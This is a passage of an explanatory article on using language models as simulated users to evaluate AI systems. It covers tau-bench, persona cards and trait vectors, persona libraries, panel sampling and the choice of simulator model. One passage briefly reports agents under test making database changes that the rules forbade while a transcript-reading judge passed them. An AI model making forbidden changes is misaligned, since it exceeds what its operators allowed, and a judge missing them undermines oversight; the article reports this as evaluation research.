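# Synthetic personas as simulated users in evaluating AI systems

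## What simulated users are and what they are used for

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person so that evaluators can test an AI system without recruiting people. It may hold a conversation with the system, answer a questionnaire about it afterwards, or do both. Product designers and market researchers usually call it a "synthetic user".

In an invented example, a researcher writes a short card describing Maureen Pike, a 61-year-old school bus driver who shops online a few times a year, hates being passed between departments, and wants a refund to her bank card for a kettle that arrived cracked. The researcher tells a language model to act as Maureen and connects it to a shop's customer-service agent, which is also a language model. Maureen writes that the kettle came broken and she wants her money back. The agent asks for the order number. She gives it and adds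 that she won't take store credit. The agent replies that the refund is on its way to her card, and she thanks it and ends the chat. The researcher then asks the model, still in character, to rate Maureen's satisfaction from 1 to 5, and it answers 5.

The card is the *persona*, a written description of a person that a language model acts out. The model acting it out is the *simulated user*, and the shop's agent is the *system under test*. Here the simulated user wrote the customer's side of the conversation (its *conversing role*) and then scored the agent (its *rating role*). A study can use either role alone. A model could rate a real customer's transcript as Maureen might, or it could converse and leave the scoring to a program. A model can also do well in one role and badly in the other. For example, it may write a believable complaint but still give every agent a 5.

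### Where the method comes from

Simulated users that converse with a system predate today's language models. Engineers of spoken dialogue systems wanted programs that would learn by trial and error what to say next, such as whether to ask for a travel date or confirm the one they had heard. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, explained that systems could in theory train on human users, but there were too many possible dialogue states and strategies to explore that way. Training often took tens of thousands of dialogues. Engineers therefore built statistical models of users and had the systems practise with them.

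Researchers also had early doubts about substituting simulated users for real ones. A year before the survey, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues observed in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that developers rarely tried the learned strategies on real users, and that nobody had investigated how well the strategies carried over to them.

Personas come from product design, where they are fictional profiles representing groups of customers. Salminen, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Large Language Models in HCI* (human-computer interaction), describe synthetic users as a continuation of this practice with one large change. Data-driven design personas summarize evidence about real users, but a commercial synthetic-user service can produce interview transcripts without any real participants, using only a description such as a low-income immigrant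 parent in Oakland who speaks no English.

The rating role owes more to survey research. The political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents and compared its answers with those of the corresponding human groups. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) treats simulated survey participants and simulated conversation partners as two uses of one method. Maureen's rating of 5 involves a little of both, because it is a survey answer about a conversation that the same model has just helped to write.

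### Why evaluators use them

Teams use simulated users mainly to save money and time. Salminen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 64% of user-research teams were short of time, 46% were short of budget and 31% had trouble recruiting participants. Lewis and Sauro report in *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users* that sellers of the method promise no participant fees and results in hours or days, rather than the weeks a human study takes. The consulting firm EY reported that one such platform, Aaru, took a day to closely reproduce the results of its 3,600-person wealth survey, which had taken six months. Constantine Papas objected that the answers were largely in the underlying models' training data.

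Repeatability may matter more to a developer. A person who has already had the kettle conversation brings expectations to the second attempt, while a simulated user can start from the same card with each version of the agent. The conversations will still differ somewhat because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so evaluators run each case several times.

Simulated users also allow tests that could harm real people. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot answers someone planning suicide cannot ethically recruit people in crisis to try an untested version, but dangerous advice given to a simulated patient hurts nobody. Salminen and colleagues point to a less creditable attraction, which is that a study on synthetic users needs no approval from an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people. This saves work regardless of the study's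 quality. They tentatively advise using synthetic users to pilot a study plan, for familiar products and for fairly uniform groups of users, and avoiding them for marginalised groups, for novel products and as a replacement for people.

### How tau-bench works

Maureen's rating cannot show whether she got her refund, because the model playing her saw only the agent's promise, not the shop's records. The benchmark tau-bench (also written τ-bench) avoids this problem by ignoring the customer's opinion. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024, and much of the evidence about the conversing role relies on it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the original set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

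1. A language model receives written instructions for playing a customer. They set out what the customer wants, with the details needed to ask for it, and may add cues about identity or manner.
2. The agent under test receives the company's policy and a set of tools, which are functions for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. It does not see the customer's instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants by talking.
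3. The two converse. The agent looks things up, asks questions, and changes the database when it judges that the policy allows the request.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state for that task. It also searches the agent's replies for any information the customer was supposed to receive.

The agent passes only if both checks succeed. It would fail if it paid Maureen's refund as store credit, even if she thanked it warmly. Tau-bench therefore uses simulated users to converse with the agent but not to rate it, so a good score is no evidence that simulated users can rate anything.

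*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much difference checking the database makes. Im ran 2,160 airline and retail episodes and scored each in several ways. A language-model judge that read the transcript repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. In 11 episodes the agent made a change that the rules forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A simple rule that checked whether a database change was expected and whether one had occurred caught all 11. The judge was not playing a customer, so the result does not transfer directly to persona ratings. But a simulated customer also works from the conversation, so its ratings could likewise be consistent without being correct.

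The database check also has faults. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions don't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent passes or fails by luck. They also found that the scoring program dropped trials in which the agent persistently returned an empty or malformed reply, instead of counting them as failures. Correcting this lowered the telecom score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 98.7% to 52.0%. Princeton HAL, in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, warns of known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. These faults are a reason to treat old tau-bench scores with some care, apart from any problems with the simulated customer.

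Sierra has since extended the benchmark twice. τ²-bench (June 2025) added a telecom support domain in which the customer also has tools and the agent must talk the customer through using them. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, τ³-bench (March 2026) added voice calls, repaired many older tasks, and introduced a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks across the four domains.

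This third version is the current one in late 2026, but the older names are still in use. Im's November paper refers to tau2-bench, and Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation, includes the banking tasks under the old name. *Tau2* also uses a grading model for part of the airline score, so the database check does not determine the whole score in every domain. Some newer variants give the customer more personality. The Hindi edition in *τ-Multilingual* (2026) has one caller who speaks a fast mixture of Hindi and English and another who is patient and speaks an Urdu-inflected Hindi.

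Other groups have adopted the same general design of multi-turn tasks with a check on the records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) applies it to 555 customer-management tasks. Its checks include whether the agent left protected records alone. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) uses 507 business workflows to measure how often an agent succeeds repeatedly. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of single attempts, but its score for succeeding in all 20 attempts at the same workflow (pass^20) was 47.5%. If every workflow had the same 66.5% chance of success, the agent would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, since 0.665²⁰ is about 0.0003. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain workflows. The agent is dependable on roughly half of them and succeeds inconsistently or not at all on the others, a difference that the single-attempt average doesn't show.

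### Terms for reading the results

When a study does ask for ratings, it normally uses a *rating scale*, a short ordered set of answers such as 1 to 5. The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The *standard deviation* measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. For n scores x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the usual sample formula is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

Five personas who answer 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and five who answer 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 have the same mean, 4. The first group's scores have *zero variance* because they are all identical, so their standard deviation is 0. The second group's standard deviation is about 1.4. Lewis and Sauro describe an attempt to replicate 14 classic social-science studies with GPT-3.5. Six of the studies could not be analysed because the simulated answers varied too little.

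A *ceiling effect* occurs when scores bunch at the top of a scale, so that the scale cannot measure differences above that point. It can affect task scores as well as opinions. On the telecom tasks of J-tau, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.4% and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 98.2%, so a better agent could barely score higher. In June 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced telecom with banking in its index of model ability, partly to separate the strongest models better. The best score in its *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, which leaves room for better agents to score higher.

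*Internal validity* is the degree to which a difference between two conditions comes from the conditions themselves rather than from something else that changed with them. Suppose the shop tests a new agent and, in the same week, switches to a newer model for playing Maureen. A higher success rate might then come from either change. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and saw its success rate move by up to 9 percentage points when they changed only the model playing the customer. *External validity* is the degree to which a result found with simulated users also holds for real ones. When Seshadri and colleagues put people in the customer's place, they found differences from the results with simulated users.

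### What a study might claim

Studies with simulated users support claims of very different strength. The table lists these claims from the easiest to the hardest to support, using the shop's agent as the example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system does not crash | Logs from many varied conversations |
| The system completes refunds for these simulated customers | A check of the shop's records over repeated runs |
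| Version B completes more of those refunds than version A | The same personas, tasks and user model for both versions |
| Real customers will get more refunds with version B | Trials of both versions with real customers |
| Real customers will be more satisfied with version B | Ratings from real customers, on a scale with room at the top |
| Experts will trust the system more than novices will | Ratings from real experts and novices who have used it |

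A simulated user that behaves like no real person can still expose a real fault, such as a crash. But a thousand conversations without a fault support claims only about conversations of that kind, because real customers may type things that no persona did. Internal validity is enough for comparing two versions of a system with the same simulated customers. Predictions about real customers also need external validity, which running more conversations with the same personas does not provide.

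The claim about experts and novices is even harder to establish because it concerns a difference between kinds of people. A researcher could write "expert" on half the persona cards and "novice" on the rest, collect the ratings, and find a gap between the two groups. Before interpreting the gap, the researcher would need a *manipulation check*, a test of whether the simulated experts showed expertise in what they asked and noticed. Even if they did, the gap might reflect only what the model has learned about how experts are supposed to feel. The researcher would have to ask real experts to find out whether they feel that way.

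## Writing the personas: traits, expertise and the population they represent

When a persona card contains only the word "expert", the language model has to infer what experts are like. Researchers can reduce this guesswork by writing more detailed cards one at a time, generating them from numbers, choosing them from a large library, or building them from records of real people. They also have to decide how many users of each kind to include, which is easy to neglect. Even if each persona is convincing, the group as a whole may not resemble any real set of customers.

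### Individually written cards

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, asked how players react when they learn that an AI opponent is superhuman. They used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns. Good players issue hundreds of commands a minute, so speed is a fair sign of skill. They devised a format called the Persona Card, named after model cards, the documentation that developers publish with machine-learning models. A team can write such cards by hand or have a language model draft them. Chua and colleagues produced their persona data with an experimental version of Google's Gemini.

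The table condenses two of the cards.

| Field | Novice card | Expert card |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 35–50, average 45 | Over 200, average 220 |
| Play style | Defensive; builds a strong economy before attacking | Builds towards a dominant late game; adapts quickly |
| Mental habits | Plays more defensively after a loss; keeps to its opening plan even when scouting suggests a change; takes events as proof that a strong economy wins | Finds a good opening plan quickly; exploits any departure from standard play; underestimates how long major technology changes take |
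| Belief updating | Slow; gives early events too much weight | Fast; acts on new information almost at once |
| Example response | Blames the last defeat on having too few units and plans an even bigger economy | Sees the opponent expanding early and plans an attack to slow it, without overextending |

To get a reaction, the researchers put the card into a longer prompt that gives the persona's name, skill and style, then what the player knows about the AI, then the state of the game. In the novice example, the player has just lost much of its army and the AI has announced a 90% probability that the player will lose. The prompt then instructs the model to consider the persona's tendency to overreact to recent losses, and to justify its rating of how appropriate the AI's message was. A second scenario, in which the personas talk to a chatbot, has a stricter template that requires whole numbers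 from 1 to 5 for toxicity, fairness and trust, followed by a short justification in the persona's voice.

The weak point is the reminder about the persona's tendencies. In the chatbot scenario, when the chatbot is presented as superhuman, the novice prompt adds that the persona is inclined to believe claims of advanced AI, and the expert prompt adds that the persona becomes particularly critical of such claims. If novices then trust the chatbot more and experts trust it less, as happened in this study, the result may simply reflect these instructions. The example prompt that names the second chatbot novice also contradicts that persona's card. It describes someone "quick to trust authority", while the card describes someone sceptical, cautious and slow to trust.

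An expert persona would be better if it described what the expert knows and left her reactions unspecified. To test the shop's refund agent, a card might describe a customer who has worked in retail for ten years and knows the usual refund rules, without adding that she loses patience with vague promises. Her reactions could still come from the model's stereotype of experienced customers, but the researcher would not have specified them in the prompt.

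Chua and colleagues also discarded any run in which the persona contradicted its card, such as when a novice brought up expert strategies, and regenerated it until the persona complied. This stops the model from drifting out of character, but it also removes a realistic kind of novice. Some real novices have watched a lot of professional matches and can talk about expert strategy without being able to carry it out. Without them, the simulated novices are more alike, and more different from the experts, than the ones the model first generated.

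Anyone can read the whole panel of these cards in a few minutes and object to it, and a team can write a card for the specific kind of difficult user it is worried about. But the published set is small, with two cards for each of three skill levels in each scenario, and the numbering of the runs allows one card to supply several ratings. Ten runs of one expert card are ten samples from a single description, so they don't represent ten different experts. The cards also have no field for evidence, so a reader can't tell which mental habits come from research on players and which are someone's assumptions about novices.

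### Traits as numbers

Writing cards individually becomes tedious beyond a few dozen, and short descriptions such as "you are an angry customer" tend to produce near-identical conversations. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*. Their team at PayPal represents each simulated customer as a list of 23 values. Six are categories such as age bracket, device and language proficiency. Twelve are behavioural traits scored between 0 and 1, including patience, assertiveness and digital literacy. The other five are emotional states, such as frustration and trust.

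The behavioural traits start from one of eight named profiles, such as "tech-savvy" or "budget-conscious", for which the team chose a base value b for each trait. A program then adds a little random noise:

t = clip(b + ε, 0, 1), where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08.

"Clip" means that the program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The program classes t as low (below 0.35), medium (from 0.35 up to 0.70) or high (0.70 and above), and puts a stock phrase for that level, rather than t itself, into the language model's prompt. For high assertiveness, the phrase describes someone direct and demanding who may be blunt.

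Suppose a profile has a base patience of 0.40. A draw of 0.45 makes the customer moderately patient, but a draw of 0.33 makes them impatient. With this amount of noise, about 27% of the profile's customers would fall into the low group. If the base were 0.52, in the middle of the medium range, only about 3% would fall into either neighbouring group. How much a profile varies therefore depends heavily on whether its author happened to pick a number near a boundary.

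Emotions also depend on the situation. The program draws a starting value for each emotion from a range set by the profile and then adjusts it. A disputed charge adds 0.25 to frustration and subtracts 0.20 from trust, so a customer who starts at 0.45 for frustration reaches 0.70 and counts as highly frustrated. Seven further rules add a sentence for certain pairs of traits. For example, a customer with low patience and high assertiveness is described as escalating quickly when blocked. A separate setting controls how clearly the customer states the problem. At its vaguest level, the customer can't use domain vocabulary, so that the agent has to ask questions.

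This approach is attractive because a researcher can lower a persona's patience, leave everything else alone and see what changes. Khedar and colleagues also measured the effect of adding noise to the trait values. With a standard deviation of 0.05, 12.4% of opening messages were near-duplicates. At 0.15 there were hardly any duplicates, but nearly a third of the traits had moved out of their intended level. They chose 0.08, where 3.1% of openings were near-duplicates and 14.7% of traits changed level.

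Across about 49,000 conversations, the agent achieved the customer's goal 51.2% of the time with the budget-conscious profile and 67.0% with the most cooperative one, according to a language-model judge. The profiles therefore change the conversations, but these results don't show whether real budget-conscious customers have that much more trouble. The low-scoring profiles describe customers as unclear, demanding or prone to mistakes, and Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that no humans had yet judged how realistic the simulated turns were. They calculate that the scheme allows almost six trillion distinct prompts, but all of them combine the same stock phrases, and those used in the experiments all started from eight profiles.

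### Choosing from a library

A team can search an existing collection of personas instead of creating new ones for each study. In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested surveys, chatbots and an online shop with personas from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a synthetic collection that the chip company NVIDIA based on population statistics. They turned each application's short description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. They did the same with the personas and kept the 50 closest to the description. The model playing each persona then generated a realistic goal for it, revealed the persona's needs gradually in short messages, and filled in the evaluation form in character.

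The procedure is quick, and no one has to pick the personas by hand. It is meant to approximate recruiting people whose background suits the product, but judging by the published examples, it tends to select personas who work in a related trade. For the medical chatbot, it selected a medical assistant who draws blood for a living, although most people who ask such a chatbot why they are tired do not work in a clinic. The beauty chatbot's persona was a licensed nail artist who experiments with her own polish formulas, the finance chatbot's was an accounting clerk, and the online shop's was a retail supervisor who compared the site's layout to a shop floor.

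Among the beauty personas, the salon users and nail professionals wanted ingredient details and professional stock that the catalogue lacked, so they gave lower ratings than people looking for practical everyday care. The average rating therefore depends partly on how many professionals the search happened to return. Searching for personas with a description of the intended customers, rather than of the product, would probably help.

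The pool was also small. Liu and colleagues bundled 336 profiles from four collections and used only the Nemotron ones for these runs, so the "nearest" 50 made up more than a seventh of the candidates. To check that the chosen personas were diverse, they compared the words in the profiles and found an average distance of about 0.82, on a scale where 1 means no shared vocabulary. That shows the profiles are worded differently, but two profiles with few words in common can still lead the model to give the same rating.

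Much larger libraries now exist. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive, each with room for 1,290 attributes, from age bracket to an interest in knitting. A team describes its audience, and the system retrieves matching personas and runs them through a survey, chatbot, website or app. About a million of the records are public.

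In *S2-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 500 million personas to simulate household finances. Each describes a household through 36 fields, such as income, assets, debt and attitudes. In one experiment, a small model trained on survey answers decided for 12 million of these households whether to put off a large purchase or borrow for it, once with a purchase and credit limit of 20,000 yuan and once with 30,000. All 2,364,307 households whose decision-maker was 65 or older put the purchase off both times, whether they were rich or poor. A large persona library gives a study varied descriptions, but the model may still respond to one field and ignore the rest.

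### Building personas from real records

Basing each persona on a real person limits how much the persona's writer can make up. Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this with interviews and survey answers from 1,052 Americans. According to Li and colleagues in *S2-MAS*, Park's team judged each simulated person against how consistently the real person repeated their own answers. Interviews can reveal details that a persona writer would not have thought to include, but they also require much of the recruitment, consent and privacy work that simulated users were supposed to avoid.

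Existing records are cheaper. About 600,000 of the personas in the MatrAIx release come from real people, and their sources are very uneven:

| Source | Personas |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 |
| Stack Overflow survey of software developers | 113,120 |
| Amazon reviewers | 97,915 |
| General Social Survey (United States) | 63,532 |
| PRISM, a study of people's preferences about AI | 1,487 |
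| MatrAIx's own volunteers | 355 |

More than half of these people were notable enough to have a Wikipedia biography, and nearly a fifth answered a survey for programmers. The personas are grounded in evidence, but a small random sample of them would poorly represent the customers of a kettle shop.

Real records also have gaps. A review history may show what someone buys and how bluntly they write, but nothing about their religion or sleep. In MatrAIx, Li and colleagues let the extracting model leave an attribute blank when the source does not support a value. For the General Social Survey, they map only 18 coded variables and leave the other attributes blank. They store the evidence for the extracted values and note whether each is stated directly or inferred.

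This is good practice, but a language model playing a persona with no recorded opinion of chatbots will usually invent one when a questionnaire asks for it, and the invented opinion then appears in the results. An evaluator could allow "no basis for an answer" as a response, or report separately the questions that the record didn't cover. Some simulations can't leave gaps at all. The household accounts in S2-MAS require a number, so a household with unknown annual income is assigned 72,000 yuan. That is defensible if readers know which households got the default.

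### Sampling the panel

Suppose the shop has 100 customers, of whom 60 are under 30 and 40 are over 65. Thirty-six are retired, all in the older group. A researcher who knows only the totals might use *independent sampling*, which draws age and employment separately, giving each persona a 60% chance of being young and a 36% chance of being retired. *Joint sampling* draws age and employment together, in the combinations that occur among real customers.

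| | Real customers | Expected with independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, retired | 0 | 21.6 |
| Under 30, not retired | 60 | 38.4 |
| Over 65, retired | 36 | 14.4 |
| Over 65, not retired | 4 | 25.6 |

More than a fifth of the simulated panel are now pensioners under 30. The totals for age and for retirement are still exactly right, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Longer cards are more likely to contain absurd combinations. If a card has ten independent pairs of attributes and each pair has a 5% chance of being absurd, about 40% of the cards will contain at least one absurd pair.

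The PayPal system draws its demographic categories independently of one another. By default, 30% of customers use a mobile app and 45% use a desktop or laptop, so about 13.5% should be using a mobile app on one of these computers. The system's seven rules for pairs of traits do not prevent such mismatches, because they describe combinations after the draw and don't change how often the combinations occur.

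MatrAIx tackles the problem by drawing attributes in order, so that each one can depend on those before it. For a possible value v of an attribute, the probability is proportional to

π(v) × r(v) × m(v).

Here π(v) is the value's share in the whole population, r(v) raises or lowers that share based on the persona's known attributes, and m(v) is 0 for forbidden combinations and 1 otherwise. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a persona whose main language is English and who lives in North America. Native English speakers make up 15% of the whole population. They are four times as common among people whose main language is English (60%) and 2.33 times as common in North America (35%), so native English gets a weight of 0.15 × 4 × 2.33 = 1.40. Fluent English gets 0.42 and basic English 0.05, and a rule excludes having no English. Dividing 1.40 by the total weight of about 1.87 gives a 75%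 probability that the persona is a native speaker.

In this example, neither clue alone puts the figure above 60%, but together they raise it to 75% because the calculation treats them as separate pieces of evidence. Language and region overlap a good deal, so the calculation may count some of the evidence twice. An exponent in the formula can weaken each clue, but someone has to choose its value. Data on the full combination of attributes would be better, but nobody has it for 1,290 attributes. S2-MAS handles far fewer attributes. It samples financial attributes jointly, given age, income and total spending, and it selected whole households for its experiment to keep their combinations of attributes intact.

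Sampling traits independently can be useful for testing whether patience or expertise changes how an agent performs. It helps to have equal numbers of patient experts, impatient experts, patient novices and impatient novices, even if one of those groups is rare in real life, because otherwise the effects of the two traits are hard to separate. But the average across these personas should not be treated as an estimate of what the shop's customers think.

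The same caution applies to *quotas*, which fix how many personas of each kind a panel contains. Suppose 2% of a shop's customers are experts and the rest are novices, but a study uses 25 personas of each kind. If the experts give an average rating of 3 and the novices 4.5, the panel's average is 3.75. Weighting the ratings by each group's real share of customers gives 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 4.5 = 4.47. The quota was sensible, since a proportional panel of 50 would contain about one expert, but the unweighted average doesn't represent the shop's customers.

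A panel of personas can aim for *coverage*, with at least one user of every kind that matters, or *representativeness*, with each kind in its real proportion. A team looking for faults mostly needs coverage. A type of customer that makes up 1% of the population would be missing from about six in ten random panels of 50, and may be the only type that triggers a particular fault. A forecast of average satisfaction needs representativeness, which no library provides much of automatically. Li and colleagues selected the synthetic part of the MatrAIx release so that the whole would approximate published figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. They describe the result as a best-effort match on those four totals. This procedure doesn't ensure that the personas are representative in how much they trust chatbots or how patient they are with refunds, which probably matter more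 to an evaluator.

### How well the libraries have held up to checks

Six people rated 100 of the MatrAIx personas drawn from real records on five questions, each scored from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.135. Internal consistency scored highest, at 4.537, and avoiding unsupported claims scored lowest, at 3.770. Li and colleagues report that the two scores were within one point of each other in 97.2% of comparisons between raters. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because 84.7% of all scores were 4 or 5. Two raters scoring independently would both give a 4 or 5 about 72% of the time, which would automatically put them within a point of each other.

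The raters judged whether a record matched its source, not whether a model given the record would behave like the person. The synthetic personas, which make up nearly all of the 8.3 billion, have no source to match, so they could not be rated this way. Their main safeguard is a set of 21 rules against contradictions, which removed 239,310 of about ten billion records.

S2-MAS used the same approach and scored higher. Six raters gave 100 personas an average of 4.570 for how faithfully they reproduced the survey fields behind them. These personas came from processed survey data and had 44 fields, whereas the constructed households have 36, so the score does not directly apply to the 500 million. The quality check also has a ceiling effect, since 591 of the 600 scores for coverage of the required facts were 5.

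Li and colleagues found that two language-model judges, DeepSeek and GLM, each came within one point of the human average in 94.0% of comparisons. They then deliberately damaged some of the S2-MAS personas. When they deleted a required fact from a persona, GLM lowered its coverage score in all 24 valid cases, but DeepSeek did so in only 2. A judge can agree with people about good personas and still miss the flaws in bad ones, so planting known errors is a better test than measuring agreement.

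The evidence for PersonaEval is weaker. Liu and colleagues report that human judges gave high scores for how well the simulated users matched their personas, but they don't say how many judges there were, and they list human evaluation of this match as future work. None of these checks involved asking members of the groups portrayed whether they recognised themselves. A few real experts could review the expert card and strike out any errors in an afternoon.

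### What to record

A second team can rebuild a panel only if the first team kept more than a summary of its demographics. For each trial, MatrAIx stores the persona, task, agent, model and random seed, and for the whole study it keeps both the population that the researcher requested and the one that the system actually supplied. Adding what the other methods need gives roughly this list:

- the full text of every card as the model received it, including any reminder of how the persona tends to react;
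- the origin of each attribute: observed, inferred, invented, filled in by default or left blank;
- for numeric traits, the base values, the noise, the values actually drawn and the phrases they triggered;
- the library and its version, the search text, the embedding model and the size of the pool searched;
- the quotas, the sampling method, the random seed and any weights applied afterwards;
- the exact version and settings of the model that played the personas;
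- the number of runs discarded, with the reasons and the discarded text.

Teams most often skimp on saving the text of the persona cards, because it is bulky and the random seed seems to make it redundant. But a seed reproduces a sample only while the persona library, its order and the sampling code stay the same. If the publisher later removes duplicate records, the same seed may pick different personas.

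## Choosing the model that plays the user and checking that it fits the persona

The same persona card can produce quite different users depending on which language model plays the user. Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human-written text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it to respond helpfully to requests, which turns it into an assistant. To simulate a user, an evaluator can prompt an assistant, use a base model, or use a model that researchers have trained on the words of real users. Most studies prompt an assistant because assistants are easy to get and will follow a card without extra training.

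### Why assistants struggle to play difficult users

Assistant training rewards answers that are complete, clear and well organised. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping the Dialogue* that real users type as little as they can, leave out details and work out what they want as they go. An impatient customer gives up halfway, a vague one forgets to mention the order number, and an ignorant one can't say what has gone wrong. These would all be faults in an assistant, so training has pushed the model away from the behaviour these personas require.

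Naous and colleagues tested how well several assistants could play users when told to be brief, spread a request over multiple messages and make the occasional typo. A detector of AI-written text gave real users' messages an average score of 90 out of 100 for seeming human, while messages from OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3. The assistants also rarely ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

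In another test, GPT-4o played a user who opened with a multiple-choice question. The other party replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. Someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, though some real people might guess, and the researchers had no human figure for comparison.

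The scores reported by Naous and colleagues support the claim that a better assistant is not reliably a better simulator, which is weaker than their own summary that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of their six measures and worse on the other three, and the larger of two Llama assistants had the same even split against the smaller one. On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini stayed in role 80% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-4o. These models are now old, so anyone choosing among the assistants of late 2026 would need to repeat the tests.

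Assistants also tend to resemble one another. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua asked a model to comment on a Reddit post about whether politics and social media ruin your life. The model gave both sides, and when a more careful prompt got it to pick one, it gave much the same reasons each time. Real commenters mocked the poster, analysed why Reddit was becoming political, or objected that ignoring politics is a privilege. Wu and Khatua also measured how predictable the replies were to another model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while the human replies were less predictable and much more varied. Using several assistants to play the users may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

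### Base models

Kang argues that researchers who report poor simulated users have mostly been using the wrong kind of model. A base model has learned from the writing of hundreds of millions of people, and assistant training narrows this mixture of voices. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so Kang gives it a life story instead of a card. The model writes the story itself, in the first person, in response to an open question such as "Tell me about yourself". The researcher then matches the stories to the demographics of a human sample, and the model continues as the person in the story. This method came closer to the answers in Pew opinion surveys than existing ways of prompting personas did.

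Base models can also go off topic. Kang's remedy is to have the base model write several candidate messages and an assistant model choose among them. This should remove nonsense, but an assistant model that tends to pick clear and cooperative messages could also make the simulated user less realistic.

Evidence on how well base models predict users is mixed. Researchers often measure this with *perplexity*, for which lower is better. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

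PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Kang found that base models predicted human turns better than assistants did. Naous and colleagues found the opposite when they gave each model a short summary of what the user wanted and measured how well it predicted that user's messages to a chatbot:

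| Conversations and model size | Base model | Assistant | Trained on user turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 1 billion parameters | 29.1 | 16.1 | 7.8 |
| WildChat, 8 billion parameters | 48.1 | 21.4 | 4.3 |
| PRISM, 1 billion parameters | 53.5 | 20.8 | 10.3 |
| PRISM, 8 billion parameters | 40.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 |

Some of the disagreement may come from the test material. Kang's tests included Reddit, while all of these conversations were with chatbots, whose format an assistant has seen far more often. Both studies still support starting with a base model. When Naous and colleagues trained models on users' messages, those that started as base models predicted users better than those that started as assistants.

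### Models trained on real users

The last column of the table covers UserLM. Naous and colleagues built it from about 344,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, then trained a base model to write the user's next message, given the summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a marker that ends the conversation. On the multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter version stayed in role 94% of the time, and its messages scored 80 out of 100 for seeming human.

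A more realistic simulated user can make a system look worse. A GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming problems when GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as the better estimate of performance with real people. This is plausible, but UserLM often added demands that were not in the original task, such as a particular function name or a ban on certain built-in commands. Real users do this too, but the experiment did not include any, so it can't show whether they do it as often or in ways that cause as much trouble.

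UserLM was trained to imitate users in general, and its input is a goal rather than a description of a person. This is a more basic limitation for studies that compare personas. Naous and colleagues leave simulating particular groups of users to future work.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) model particular people in *HumanLM*. They collected comments, reviews, emails and chatbot messages from about 26,000 real users, and for most users they summarised up to 20 early responses into a profile. A model trained only to imitate the responses picked up people's tone but often took the opposite side. On a 100-point measure of agreement with what the person said, it averaged 6.5, against 9.5 for the same model before training.

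HumanLM instead learns to infer the belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style behind a person's response. During training, the model reads a post and a profile and proposes, for example, the person's stance ("disagrees with the policy") or emotion ("sympathy for the victims"). A language-model judge compares several proposals with the person's real response, and the training reinforces the better ones. The trained model averaged 13.2 on the same measure, which is a clear improvement but still leaves most of what people said unmatched.

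Wu and colleagues also asked 111 online workers to write their own reply to a Reddit post and compare it with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was judged the closest by 41.4% of the workers, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model's and 27.9% for that of a model trained without the intermediate steps. All three were small models, so the study does not show whether a leading assistant with a good prompt would have done better.

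### Whether blind judges can recover the trait

Whichever model plays the user, the evaluator has to check that it shows the assigned trait. The obvious method is to show parts of the conversation to judges who haven't seen the card and ask them to guess the trait. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *InterviewPlayground* with simulated participants for testing AI interviewers, which are chatbots that conduct research interviews.

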